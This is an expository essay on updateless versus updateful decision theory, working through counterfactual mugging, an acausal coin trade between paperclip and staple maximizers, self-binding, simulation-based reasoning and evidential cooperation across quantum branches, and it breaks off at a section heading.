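The formulas differ in two ways, and MacDermott and colleagues argue that an agent needs both changes to act as it would have precommitted to act. An agent that evaluates policies but still conditions on having seen tails values paying at −$100 and refusing at $0, so it refuses, just as it would if it evaluated acts.

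An agent that ignores its observation but still chooses single acts can also go wrong. Wei Dai found this fault in his original rule, and abramdemski and JoshuaFox illustrate it in *Updateless Decision Theory* with another coin toss. An agent sees how the coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20. It gets the money only if a simulation of it that sees the coin land the other way makes the same choice. If the agent thinks the simulation will choose $10 with probability t, choosing $10 is worth 10t and choosing $20 is worth 20 × (1 − t), so it chooses $10 whenever t is above two thirds. An agent that evaluates whole policies sees that "choose $20 whatever the coin shows" is best.

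### From one agent to two

The coin trade looks much like counterfactual mugging to the paperclip maximizer.

| | Counterfactual mugging | Coin trade, for the paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of giving | $100 after tails | 10^10 paperclips after heads |
| Possible gain | $10,000 after heads | 10^20 paperclips after tails |
| Who decides whether the gain arrives | Omega, by a fixed rule | the staple maximizer, for its own ends |

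In counterfactual mugging, a single agent's policy determines what happens in both branches. Its two possible selves want the same thing, and the one that pays does so to benefit the other. In the coin trade, the paperclip maximizer's policy determines only what happens after heads, and the outcome after tails depends on an agent with a different goal, which must also be willing to give something up. Being updateless therefore doesn't commit an agent to the trade, since it still has no reason to give to a partner that never gives.

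It also matters how the agent thinks its policy is connected to the other agent's. MacDermott and colleagues compare several ways of deciding in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent with identical source code, and in the version of Newcomb's Problem with two transparent boxes. One of these is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed. An agent that follows it chooses as if it were settling what its decision procedure does wherever that procedure runs.

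| Way of deciding | Transparent boxes | Identical opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Updateful causal | takes both | defects |
| Updateful evidential | takes both | cooperates |
| Updateless causal | takes one | defects |
| Updateless evidential | takes one | cooperates |
| Functional (updateless) | takes one | cooperates |

An updateless causal agent still defects against its twin, because changing its own policy has no physical effect on the twin's. In the coin trade, it would also keep the universe if its only link to the staple maximizer were a correlation. But if the staple maximizer will read the agent's program before acting, the program affects what the staple maximizer does, so the agent has a reason to give.

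Functional decision theory avoids this limitation, but it requires facts about what would follow if a fixed procedure gave a different output. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet say how an agent would learn these facts, even in principle. They think updateless evidential decision theory is probably a substitute, since it requires only probabilities.

### Agents that would rewrite themselves

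The updateless view gets much of its support from an argument about reflective consistency. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009) introduces the argument with Parfit's Hitchhiker. In this problem, a driver will take a man stranded in a desert to town only if the man would pay on arrival, and the driver can tell whether he really would. A causal decision theorist would have no reason to pay once he was in town, so the driver leaves him to die. Yudkowsky argues that an agent able to modify itself would soon stop deciding this way if it expected to face such problems. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), he claims more broadly that causal and evidential agents would both choose to imitate followers of his theory on a large class of problems.

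Counterfactual mugging was at first one of the problems that Yudkowsky's theory couldn't solve. After seeing Wei Dai's proposal, he thought that any agent that expected such muggings might have to adopt it to be reflectively consistent, although he found some of its consequences hard to accept.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) apply the argument to an agent that uses causal decision theory and is about to be copied and play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. If it changes nothing, both copies will defect and get 1 each. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate, both will cooperate and get 2 each. Causal decision theory therefore recommends that the agent stop using causal decision theory. But if the agent can rewrite itself only after the copying, it declines, even though its preferences are the same, because its choice no longer affects the other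 copy.

Timing matters in counterfactual mugging too. Abramdemski and JoshuaFox consider an Omega that makes its prediction by scanning the agent and running a simulation. A causal agent would commit to paying if given the chance before the scan. After the scan it would refuse to commit, even if nobody had yet seen the coin, because it could no longer affect the simulation. An evidential agent would commit at any time before learning the result, as long as it regarded its choice as correlated with the simulation's, but it would refuse once it knew the coin had landed tails.

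An agent that rewrites itself may therefore not become fully updateless. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a case they call retro blackmail. A researcher has a copy of an agent's original code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent may rewrite itself before the researcher decides, but a causal agent sees no benefit in doing so, because the researcher's forecast is based on the original code and nothing the agent does now can change it. If the agent expects the virus to be released, it would rather pay $100 million than lose $150 million, and it might even spend millions to keep its ability to pay.

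On their analysis, a causal agent would rewrite itself to honour arrangements that depend on its conduct from then on, but not those that depend on earlier copies of it. In the coin trade, it would then give if the staple maximizer studies it after the rewriting, but not if the staple maximizer studied it only before. The self-rewriting argument therefore counts against ordinary causal decision theory, but does not show that all causal agents would become fully updateless.

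An agent that wants to rewrite itself may not be defective. Suppose Omega threatened everything an agent held dear unless it adopted some absurd way of deciding. The agent would adopt it, but nobody would conclude that its old way of deciding was faulty. This example comes from the discussion under Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness*, where a participant suggests a narrower test. An agent is inconsistent if it regrets decisions it will make because of belief changes that it can foresee and that are part of its normal operation. Learning how a coin landed is a normal change of belief, so by this test an agent is inconsistent if it wants to bind itself against later refusing to keep the deal.

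The narrower test avoids the counterexample, but it assumes that the agent should side with its earlier judgment. An agent that refuses after tails can agree that its past self would have wanted it to pay, and still deny that this gives it a reason to. Researchers have since studied formally which agents would keep their way of deciding. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch conditions under which agents using several versions of updateless decision theory would keep using them. Such results can show that a way of deciding is stable, but an agent could still be mistaken to decide that way.

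### Deals that nobody foresaw

Precommitment helps only with deals that the agent foresees. An updateless agent acts as though it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make, so it doesn't need to foresee each deal.

MacDermott and colleagues give expected payoffs for the game with transparent boxes when the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. An agent that would take both boxes can expect about $11,000, because it usually finds the million-dollar box empty. An agent that has bound itself to leave the thousand dollars whenever it sees the million can expect $990,010. An agent that never thought about the problem until it saw the boxes can expect the same amount if it then acts as it would have bound itself to act. This is because the predictor responds to what the agent would do, whether a contract or a way of thinking is responsible.

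Soares and Fallenstein also argue that choosing policies can never do worse than choosing acts after updating. An agent that chooses among policies can always pick the policy of doing whatever an updating agent would do, and it picks something else only if that is better. This is correct if expected utility is calculated from the starting beliefs. But an updating agent prefers to use its current beliefs, under which paying after tails is $100 worse than refusing. The argument therefore can't persuade someone who doubts that the starting beliefs still matter.

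The starting beliefs also have to cover other predictors. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega, and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Even after Omega arrives, an updateless agent still counts what its policy would have earned if No-mega had come instead. It therefore has to judge how likely each predictor was at the start, and it may reasonably think that No-mega was much less likely than Omega.

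An updateless agent doesn't need to have considered a deal beforehand, but its starting beliefs must give the deal some probability. *Open-minded updatelessness* examines agents that discover possibilities they had never conceived of and have to construct new starting beliefs. When such discoveries can happen, no decision procedure can in general both be optimal by the agent's starting beliefs and satisfy a condition for safety from exploitation.

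### When learning makes an agent poorer

Free information ordinarily can't make a rational agent expect to do worse, since the agent can ignore it. Counterfactual mugging seems to break this rule for an evidential agent that updates. If Omega asks the agent to decide without seeing the coin, it agrees to pay after tails and expects to gain $4,950. If it sees the coin first, it refuses to pay after tails, and its expected gain falls to zero. It should therefore be willing to pay almost $4,950 not to look.

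A small card game has the same structure without a mysterious benefactor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's own penalties make it best for him to state what he believes. He can't see Alice's face, but he is very good at working out how she reasons. They play only once, and Alice has drawn a low card.

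If Alice shows her low card, Bob states a probability of zero that it is high, and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card. That policy has an expected loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob learns nothing and states a probability of one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. Never showing is the better policy, even though it costs her 25 cents now that she has drawn a low card.

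If Alice updates on her card, she will show it when it is low, so she expects to lose 50 cents if she looks. If she doesn't look, and Bob knows this, she will leave the card face down and lose only 25 cents. She should therefore be willing to pay up to 25 cents for a blindfold. An updateless Alice doesn't need one, because she can look at a low card and still keep it hidden. The same reasoning may explain why people who sometimes have secrets refuse to answer questions even when they have nothing to hide.

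A rational agent may lose by learning something. Hirshleifer's traders, who are rational, also lose when the news arrives before they can insure. Alice's loss is different, because nobody withdraws an offer when she sees her card. She loses only because Bob can foresee how she will react to it, and she controls that reaction. This is a stronger argument against her updating than an appeal to the general value of information.

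Updateless agents don't escape every such loss either. According to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, an updateless agent lets new information affect its later acts only when it expects this to be better, given its starting beliefs. Other agents may be able to exploit this dependence, and the updateless agent may then decide in advance to ignore otherwise useful information.

### Losing on both sides of the coin

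In counterfactual mugging and the card game, an agent that refuses to sacrifice anything does better in one of the two branches. Defenders of the updateless view looked for a case where such an agent does worse in both, and found the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent the result, and asks for $100 whichever way it lands. Omega then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

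| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

The game consists of two counterfactual muggings, one on each side of the coin. The agent saves $100 by refusing on one side, whatever it would do on the other. But if it refuses on both sides for this reason, it gets nothing however the coin lands, whereas paying on both would have left it with $9,900 either way. So nobody can defend its refusal by saying that the coin landed in refusers' favour.

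This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks an agent should disregard what it would have done in situations it knows did not occur. An updateful causal agent has this problem because, once it knows the coin landed heads, it believes it can no longer affect what it would have done after tails, and so it keeps its $100.

An updateful evidential agent can pay without caring about the other branch at all. After heads, let c be the probability that it would have paid after tails, given that it pays now, and let d be the same probability given that it refuses now. Paying is better when (c − d) × $10,000 exceeds $100, so c only needs to exceed d by more than 0.01. An agent that reasons the same way in both cases will normally find a much larger difference. It pays because its choice is good evidence that Omega is about to give it $10,000 in the branch it is actually in.

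Defenders of the updateless view have tried to weaken this link by having Omega ask for $200 after tails and $100 after heads, so that paying after heads no longer guarantees that the agent would pay after tails. This change does little to make the agent consider whole policies. After tails, the evidential agent still pays if the difference in probabilities is greater than 0.02, so it would refuse only if it saw almost no connection between its two choices.

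The same agent refuses in ordinary counterfactual mugging. After tails, none of Omega's predictions can bring it any money, however strongly its choices are correlated, so paying would only lose it $100. The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma therefore shows that what an agent would do in a hypothetical situation can affect what it actually gets, but it doesn't show that the agent should give anything up for a branch that never happened.

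Abramdemski and JoshuaFox point out an exception. If Omega predicts by running simulations, causal and evidential agents may both pay when they think they might be inside one. Suppose an agent that sees tails assigns probability s to being the simulation, and cares about how much money the real agent receives. If it is the simulation, paying earns the real agent $10,000. If it is real, paying costs $100. It should pay when s × 10,000 exceeds (1 − s) × 100, or when s is above about 1 percent. This gives an updateful agent a reason to pay only because it is uncertain which branch it is in, so the reason disappears if Omega predicts the agent's choice without simulating it.

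### All-upside and mixed-upside cases

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates cases by who gains from updateless reasoning. In what he calls all-upside cases, the agent making the decision is itself better off. In mixed-upside cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in.

Parfit's Hitchhiker is an all-upside case. The man who pays in town loses money, but he would have died in the desert if he were someone who wouldn't pay. The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma is also all-upside, because always paying beats never paying however the coin lands. The card game and the coin trade are mixed. In the card game, an Alice with a low card loses 25 cents so that an Alice with a high card loses 75 cents less.

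A commenter objected that the gains go to other possible selves in both kinds of case. He thought the cases differ in whether the agent could rule out its present situation by acting differently. A traveller who wouldn't pay would never have reached the town where he has to decide, but an agent that wouldn't pay Omega can still find itself facing tails and a request for $100. Similarly, according to a reply in the same discussion, an all-upside commitment excludes some possibilities in a way that is definitely an improvement, whereas a mixed-upside one is a gamble.

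The hitchhiker's example therefore can't show what the winner of the coin trade should do. Demski thinks that any natural theory that handles mixed-upside cases will also handle all-upside ones, but that the reverse doesn't hold. He cites an existing theory that handles only all-upside cases. Someone can accept updateless reasoning for the hitchhiker and still reject it for the paperclip maximizer.

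Demski also observes that the claim of higher expected value in mixed-upside cases depends entirely on the agent's starting beliefs. With a fair coin this causes little trouble, because both maximizers can agree that each had an even chance of winning. The right odds are much harder to determine when the "coin" is a mathematical fact, which a good enough reasoner could have worked out from the start.

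## The view that only commitments actually made should bind

An updateful agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging after the coin lands tails, because it never agreed to pay and now knows that its $100 will buy nothing. It can still accept most of what defenders of the updateless view say: that the arrangement was a good bet before the toss, that it would have signed up if asked, and that agents who pay do better on average. But it sees no reason to act as if it had made a commitment just because it would have made one.

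### Hearing of the deal too late

In Newcomb's Problem, an agent who acts as if she had committed herself to taking one box usually finds the million there, just as if she really had. But after tails in counterfactual mugging, an agent does better by acting as if she had never committed herself, because she keeps her $100. Yudkowsky defended taking one box on the ground that rational agents should win, and the same slogan seems to support keeping the money.

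Someone who refuses to pay after tails can dismiss the higher average payoff of people who pay as a circular argument, since the average counts the heads branch. Defenders of paying reply that her argument is circular too, because evaluating the choice using only what she believes after tails already assumes that she should update. Any way of deciding looks good by its own standard at the moment of choice, so they would rather compare ways of deciding from the position of someone who is still working out which to adopt. Anyone thinking about counterfactual mugging in the abstract is in that position. Such a person hasn't seen a coin land, and a habit of paying looks better to them than a habit of refusing.

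This is a good reason to become someone who pays in future, but a weaker reason to pay if, as the problem stipulates, Omega is already waiting and the agent has never thought about the matter. Some defenders of paying concede that an agent might reasonably refuse a few times before it learns to pay, and that a single case with nothing to learn from may have no clearly right answer.

The small sum also makes paying look easier than it is. Suppose Omega instead asks for her hand after tails, and would have saved her life after heads. Defenders of paying compare this to losing a hand to save a friend who would have taken the same risk for her. But losing her hand would save the friend, whereas after tails it would save nobody.

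She could also pay as a hedge. If she gives the updateless view probability p, and values paying at $4,950 if that view is right and −$100 if it is wrong, she should pay when p is above about 2 percent. Hedging may be sensible for someone facing Omega, but it doesn't help her decide which view is right.

### Earlier and later selves

The philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of *time-slice rationality* gives the refusal a theoretical basis. It holds that what a person should do at a given time depends on her beliefs and values at that time, and that her earlier selves have no special authority over her. DiGiovanni uses it to argue against *dynamic consistency*, the requirement that an agent's later choices fit the plan it would have chosen earlier.

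Suppose Early is a person before she learns some fact and Late is the same person afterward. They want the same things but have different evidence, and there is no neutral body of evidence that both have to use. For Late, Early is like another agent with the same values. Late may need to coordinate with her but has no duty to obey her. If their choices together leave them worse off than some other sequence would have, neither necessarily chose badly, because Late was choosing only her own act.

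In Newcomb's Problem with two transparent boxes, Early may intend to leave the thousand dollars behind. Late then sees a million in one box and a thousand in the other. DiGiovanni argues that Early's intention doesn't oblige Late to leave the thousand, just as one person's support for a social norm doesn't oblige everyone else to follow it. If Early can really bind Late, she should, and she doesn't need an updateless theory to justify it.

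But people carry out their intentions all the time, always after some delay. DiGiovanni replies that usually either the person learns nothing relevant in between, or the intention produces the behaviour and leaves nothing to decide. When people do get their later selves to follow through, they often have help. Someone who resolved to go to the gym has built up some momentum, and someone who promised to keep a secret has a conscience. A paperclip maximizer that sees heads has no such help, and it would lose 10^10 paperclips by following through.

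Joe Carlsmith raised a difficulty for this view using Parfit's Hitchhiker. In the desert, the traveller would gladly set a bomb to blow off his arm if he failed to pay in town, so Carlsmith asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni replies with a case in which the traveller's mother, who values his life as much as he does, finds him safe in town with the driver, who is frail and harmless. The driver demands that she burn $5, and nobody would find it puzzling if she refused. The traveller would have a reason to pay if he had actually set the bomb, but wishing he had set it doesn't give him one.

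The updateless view relies on the fact that the driver predicted what the traveller would do, not what his mother would do, and the comparison leaves this out. The traveller would have died if he were someone who refuses, and nothing similar is true of his mother. DiGiovanni can answer that the traveller is now as certain as his mother that he is safe. The example therefore makes the time-slice view vivid, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the prediction still matters.

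DiGiovanni accepts that Early might do well to convince herself that the updateless view is true. Time-slice rationality is a standard for judging choices, and believing in that standard may not be the best way to meet it. But Early gains nothing if Late would still back out, because a partner that predicts well would not mistake Early's intention for a commitment. DiGiovanni suspects that people often make this mistake.

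### Whether the inability to bind oneself is an excuse

A defender of updateful choice can blame these losses on the agent's inability to bind itself. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, finds this defence in a paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, and formulates it as the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a decision theory's counterintuitive results do not count against it if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

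In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but she loses 10 units if she accepts infinitely many. One more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so she is better off taking any given piece, whatever she does about the others. So she takes them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had taken none. If she could bind herself, she would take, say, the first hundred and stop.

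The Binding Principle would excuse many updateful agents that miss out on the coin trade, because they would have joined it if they could have bound themselves in time. But it doesn't excuse all of them. Meacham considers a predictor that makes its prediction before the agent is born. A causal decision theorist can't affect that prediction by binding herself, so she still takes both boxes and gets only a thousand dollars. A causal paperclip maximizer would be in the same position if the staple maximizer had predicted its conduct before it existed.

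Meacham rejects the principle because an agent that can bind itself has more options and so faces a different problem. Telling Eve that she would be fine if she could bind herself only describes a situation she isn't in. Omniscience would help her too, but nobody excuses a theory's bad advice on the ground that an omniscient agent wouldn't need it.

He does accept the weaker principle that a theory isn't at fault for a bad result if no theory could avoid it without binding. But some theories can avoid such results without binding, and his own example is *committal decision theory*, which tells an agent to do whatever it would have bound itself to do, given its initial beliefs and values. The agent needs no willpower or foresight and need not have made any commitment. This theory is very close to the updateless rule.

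Meacham admits that such rules also have counterintuitive results. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy would be to go and not drink, so according to committal decision theory she should go, even though she will probably drink once she is there. An agent that acts as if it had bound itself can end up much worse off if it then fails to carry out the rest of the commitment.

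Meacham's argument works against anyone who agrees that Eve's loss counts against her theory but tries to excuse the loss. It has less force against DiGiovanni, who thinks a series of choices can turn out badly even if none of them is irrational.

### Resolute and sophisticated choice

Philosophers and economists had argued about plans like these long before anyone discussed acausal trade. A *sophisticated* chooser works out what she would do at each later stage and considers only plans she would carry out. A *resolute* chooser, whom Edward McClennen defended in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), chooses the best plan and later carries it out because she chose it. A sophisticated paperclip maximizer foresees that it would keep the universe after heads, so it joins the trade only if it can bind itself, whereas a resolute one can join without any means of enforcement.

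Resolute choice still depends on a plan that the agent actually adopted. Meacham notes that this separates McClennen's proposal, and a similar one by David Gauthier, from committal decision theory. A resolute agent that first hears of the coin trade after heads has no plan to carry out, so it can keep the universe.

Gauthier's version, in "Assure and Threaten" (1994), might not require the winner to hand over the universe even if it had adopted the plan. On his test, an agent should continue with a plan only if it expects to do better by continuing than if it had never adopted it. The hitchhiker meets this condition because he is alive and would otherwise be dead. The winner of the coin trade does not, because it gets no paperclips by continuing and would have had 10^10 without the plan.

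Sophisticated choosers can point out that control over a whole plan isn't always an advantage. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, describes a game with an empty transparent box and an opaque box that holds $100 if a predictor expected the player to take only that box. The player can take one box, take both, or let a coin decide. The predictor always foresees which option she chooses, but not how the coin lands. She then bets on whether the predictor foresaw how many boxes she took. A bet that it did wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it didn't wins $75 or loses $25.

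Under the form of causal decision theory that Schwarz prefers, a player who makes the two choices separately takes one box, bets on the predictor and gets $125. A player who chooses a whole plan at once can't settle on that plan, because she would then be sure that the box held $100, and taking both boxes and betting against the predictor would pay $175. Settling on any other plan that fixes the number of boxes would similarly make a different plan look better. She can settle only on tossing the coin and betting against the predictor, which is worth $75 on average, so being able to bind herself leaves her $50 worse off on average.

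This refutes the general assumption that a rational agent must be willing to carry out, step by step, whatever plan it would rationally choose. But it doesn't settle the coin trade, where the winner has learned how the coin landed and agents that can bind themselves get better offers. Schwarz's player learns nothing about the world between her two choices, and she does worse as a planner because planners get worse options. The reasoning in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* does carry over to the coin trade. Schwarz argues that an agent should treat its future acts like those of another agent, because it directly controls only what it does now.

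### Binding from now on

An updateful agent still has good reason to bind itself to a trade between branches before a coin toss if its partner will respond. The outcome of the coin trade depends on when the paperclip maximizer first considers it.

Suppose the coin will be tossed on Friday. On Monday the paperclip maximizer rewrites its program so that it will hand over the universe after heads. The staple maximizer will read that program on Tuesday, and will hand over the universe after tails if and only if the program will do the same after heads. The paperclip maximizer joins the trade because rewriting its program ensures that it will receive the universe after tails.

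If the staple maximizer has only a copy of the program from Sunday, a causal agent declines to bind itself because, like Soares and Fallenstein's self-rewriting agent, it benefits only from predictions that its new program can still influence. An evidential agent may still bind itself if it thinks that binding itself is good evidence that the partner foresaw the commitment.

In the second version, the coin has already landed, but the paperclip maximizer hasn't looked. It still gives heads a probability of one half, so it makes the same decision as before. The decision depends on whether the staple maximizer has yet to read the program, not on the date of the toss itself.

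The value of binding changes gradually with the strength of a hint about the result. Suppose the paperclip maximizer gives heads a probability of h, and its partner will reliably hand over the universe if, and only if, the maximizer would do the same. If a universe can hold only 10 of the winner's own good or 20 of the other's, binding is worthwhile when (1 − h) × 20 exceeds h × 10, that is, when h is below two thirds. With the original payoffs, it is worthwhile until the odds on heads reach ten billion to one.

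In the third version, the paperclip maximizer knows that the coin landed heads before it first thinks of the deal. If it bound itself now, it would lose 10^10 paperclips and gain none, so it keeps the universe. If it knew that the coin had landed tails, it would gladly declare that it would have handed over the universe after heads. But it would give up nothing by saying so, so the staple maximizer would learn very little from the declaration.

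These are the choices of an updateful agent in the three versions:

| What the agent knows | Partner will read its program later | Partner has already read it |
|---|---|---|
| The toss is still to come | binds itself | binds itself only if it is evidential and the correlation is strong enough |
| The coin has landed, but it hasn't seen the result | binds itself | binds itself only if it is evidential and the correlation is strong enough |
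| The coin landed heads | keeps the universe | keeps the universe |

### One general commitment

An agent that commits to one deal at a time will miss deals it doesn't foresee. An intermediate proposal is for the agent to make a single general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. An agent that adopts this proposal can still accept the updateful account of rational choice, and regard the commitment as a way to make its later self act irrationally when that is beneficial.

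Blackmail shows the appeal of a general commitment. Omega knows something embarrassing about a person and will threaten to reveal it only if it predicts that she would pay $100 to keep it quiet. If she has committed never to pay and Omega predicts well, it won't threaten her. A general commitment gives her this protection even if she has never thought about blackmail.

It is less clear that people can make such a commitment. Advocates point out that deciding in the evening to get up early can be enough to get someone out of bed. Keeping the commitment is much harder in a variation on William MacAskill's "Bomb" case, in which someone has to take one of two transparent boxes. The left one contains a live bomb that will burn her to death, and the right one will cover her home in glitter. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there only because it predicted that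 she would take the right box. If she would have accepted that tiny risk of death to avoid hours of cleaning, the general commitment requires her to take the left box, even though she can see the bomb. Anyone who would take the right box never had the commitment in this case.

The proposal also leaves open *when* a commitment has to look good in order to bind. If the proposal covers only what looks worth committing to today, an updateful agent can adopt it, but it then binds the agent only from now on and doesn't cover a toss that the agent already knows it has won. If it covers whatever would have looked good before the agent knew anything, it requires the winner in the third version to hand over the universe. The winner would lose 10^10 paperclips by adopting that form, so it has no updateful reason to do so. Advocates say that any agent should obviously make the general commitment, but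 this is true only of the more limited form.

### The possibility of being the simulation

An updateful agent may also pay if it suspects that it is the simulation on which Omega bases its prediction. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out how far this reasoning extends. In Newcomb's Problem, a causal agent that thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated values taking one box at $499,500 more than taking both, because if it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill that box.

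The same reasoning applies to the coin trade. Suppose that after tails, 60 percent of the time the staple maximizer simulates a paperclip maximizer that sees heads, and copies the simulation's choice. The rest of the time it chooses at random, so overall it matches the paperclip maximizer's choice 80 percent of the time. A paperclip maximizer that sees heads could be the real winner or the simulation. One rule for such cases is that an agent should give each situation a probability proportional to the number of instances of itself it expects in that situation. Before the toss, the expected number of real winners is 0.5 and the expected number of simulations is 0.3, so the agent's probability of being the simulation is 0.375.

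By handing over the universe, the agent gains 20 paperclips if it is the simulation and loses 10 if it is real. The expected gain is 7.5 and the expected loss is 6.25, so it hands the universe over. If the partner simulates only 40 percent of the time, the partner's choice matches the agent's 70 percent of the time, and the agent's probability of being the simulation falls to about 0.29. The expected gain is then 5.7 and the expected loss is 7.1, so the agent keeps the universe. An agent comparing policies before the toss would reach the same answers.

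Cooper and colleagues prove a much more general result. They allow the behavior of predictors and other agents to depend on the agent's policy in any smooth enough way, without jumps or corners. For every such problem, they construct beliefs about where the agent might be under which a causal agent can follow the policy that is best ex ante. One of their constructions doesn't model the partner as running simulations.

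However, the theorems show only that the best policy is among those the agent may follow. For example, suppose a driver will pass two junctions that look the same to her, and she can't remember whether she has already passed one. She gets 1 for turning off at the first, 0 for turning off at the second, and 2 for driving straight on at both. She should plan to drive straight on. But if she expects to turn off whenever she reaches a junction, driving on at the first would lead her to turn off at the second and get 0. Turning off at both is also permitted, because it looks best to her if she expects to do it.

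In one of the paper's examples, a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, three policies pass the test. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.88 is worth about 2.19, the most of any policy, so an updateless agent would choose it. Always defecting is worth about 2.08. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 is worth about 1.68, the least of any policy.

The results also fail if a partner's behavior can change abruptly, for example if the partner gives only to agents whose probability of giving is above some threshold. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such problem, no reasonable beliefs about the agent's location permit the best policy.

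This reasoning is harder to justify when the partner doesn't simulate. A staple maximizer that finds a proof about the paperclip maximizer's program, as FairBot does, doesn't run any computation that the paperclip maximizer could think it is. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might still identify with an accurate prediction, because the prediction matches what it does. To do so, the agent would have to accept much more than that it might be inside a simulation. And if the agent really knows that it is the winner after heads, neither argument gives it a reason to hand over the universe.

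### Why the date of binding should matter

Suppose two paperclip maximizers have each won a coin toss. One bound itself to the deal before the toss, and the other first heard of the deal after winning. On the updateful view, the first has nothing left to decide, and the second should keep the universe. Defenders of the updateless view find it arbitrary to treat the agents differently just because the second didn't think of the deal in time. Both want the same thing, know how the coin landed, and would have approved of the deal beforehand.

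Meacham considers the natural response that it is reasonable for an agent to act on its current beliefs, not its initial ones. He thinks this is hard to turn into an argument. If "reasonable" means what standard decision theory recommends, the response assumes that standard decision theory is right. If it means what committal decision theory recommends, an agent that follows committal decision theory is already acting reasonably given its current beliefs. But DiGiovanni similarly objects that appeals to the best policy assume that the agent's old beliefs still count.

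A better answer from the updateful side is that binding oneself has effects. On Monday, the first agent put a giver's program where its partner could read it. Nothing the second agent does after heads can have the same effect. Defenders of the updateless view reply that a good partner predicted the choice the second agent is now making, so handing over the universe would show that the agent had been a giver all along. That may be true, but having been a giver gains the agent no paperclips after heads.

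Defenders of the updateless view also have to say whose earlier judgment the second agent should respect. Cooper and colleagues point out that the best commitment for a causal agent can depend on the date from which one judges it. If a predictor relied on the agent's genes, the agent could influence the prediction only from an imagined standpoint before its birth, where it chose its own genes. DiGiovanni objects that the agent had no earlier self at that standpoint who could have wanted the commitment.

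## The view that correlated choices suffice when the other branches exist

An updateful agent keeps the universe after heads because giving it up can do no good in a branch that never happened. But if the toss was a quantum event and the many-worlds interpretation is true, the tails branch also exists, and a staple maximizer controls it. An agent that cares about paperclips wherever they are may then have a reason to hand over its universe, even though it knows which branch it is in and never promised anything.

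The reason comes from evidential decision theory. The paperclip maximizer can't affect the staple maximizer in the other branch, but if the two reason alike, its own decision is evidence of what the staple maximizer decides. In 2017, Oesterheld developed a general theory of cooperation based on such evidence. He called it multiverse-wide superrationality, but it is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds. Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, say its core idea is that an agent's decisions "influence" what similar agents do, even if those others never observe the agent's behavior or its effects. They put the word in quotation marks because the influence isn't causal.

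In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent that cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world where little suffering is left. It can do 1 more unit of good by its own standards, or 100 units by the standards of distant agents who value things like art and science. One of those distant agents lives in a world full of interesting things, where she could relieve a great deal of suffering while giving up little that she values. If the two think alike, each can treat its own generosity as evidence that the other is generous too.

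### The coin trade with a quantum coin

Suppose a quantum device decides the coin trade, and the heads and tails branches have equal weight, which plays the role of probability in quantum mechanics. After seeing heads, the paperclip maximizer is certain that it is in the heads branch, and it believes that there is also a tails branch where the staple maximizer has won. It values a paperclip equally in either branch.

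Under the modest payoffs, the winner's universe can hold 10 of its own good or 20 of the other's. Suppose the paperclip maximizer thinks the staple maximizer will hand over its universe with probability 0.8 if the paperclip maximizer does the same, and 0.2 if it doesn't.

| Paperclip maximizer's choice | Paperclips in the heads branch | Expected paperclips in the tails branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
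| hands over | 0 | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 16 |
| keeps | 10 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 14 |

The paperclip maximizer therefore hands over the universe. It adds up the outcomes in two branches that both exist. An agent that hadn't yet seen the coin would multiply each branch by a probability of one half, so its totals would be half as large. Halving both totals doesn't change which is larger, so the condition for giving is the same in both cases.

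The paperclip maximizer takes into account everything it knows. When it sees heads, it learns which branch it is in, but it gets no evidence against its earlier expectation that a staple maximizer would win in a tails branch. It gives because of what it believes now, whereas an updateless agent gives because of the odds it started with. Someone who thinks that earlier selves have no authority over later ones can therefore accept its choice. This reasoning doesn't apply to counterfactual mugging because of Nesov's stipulation about quantum branches.

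### The same trade with an ordinary coin

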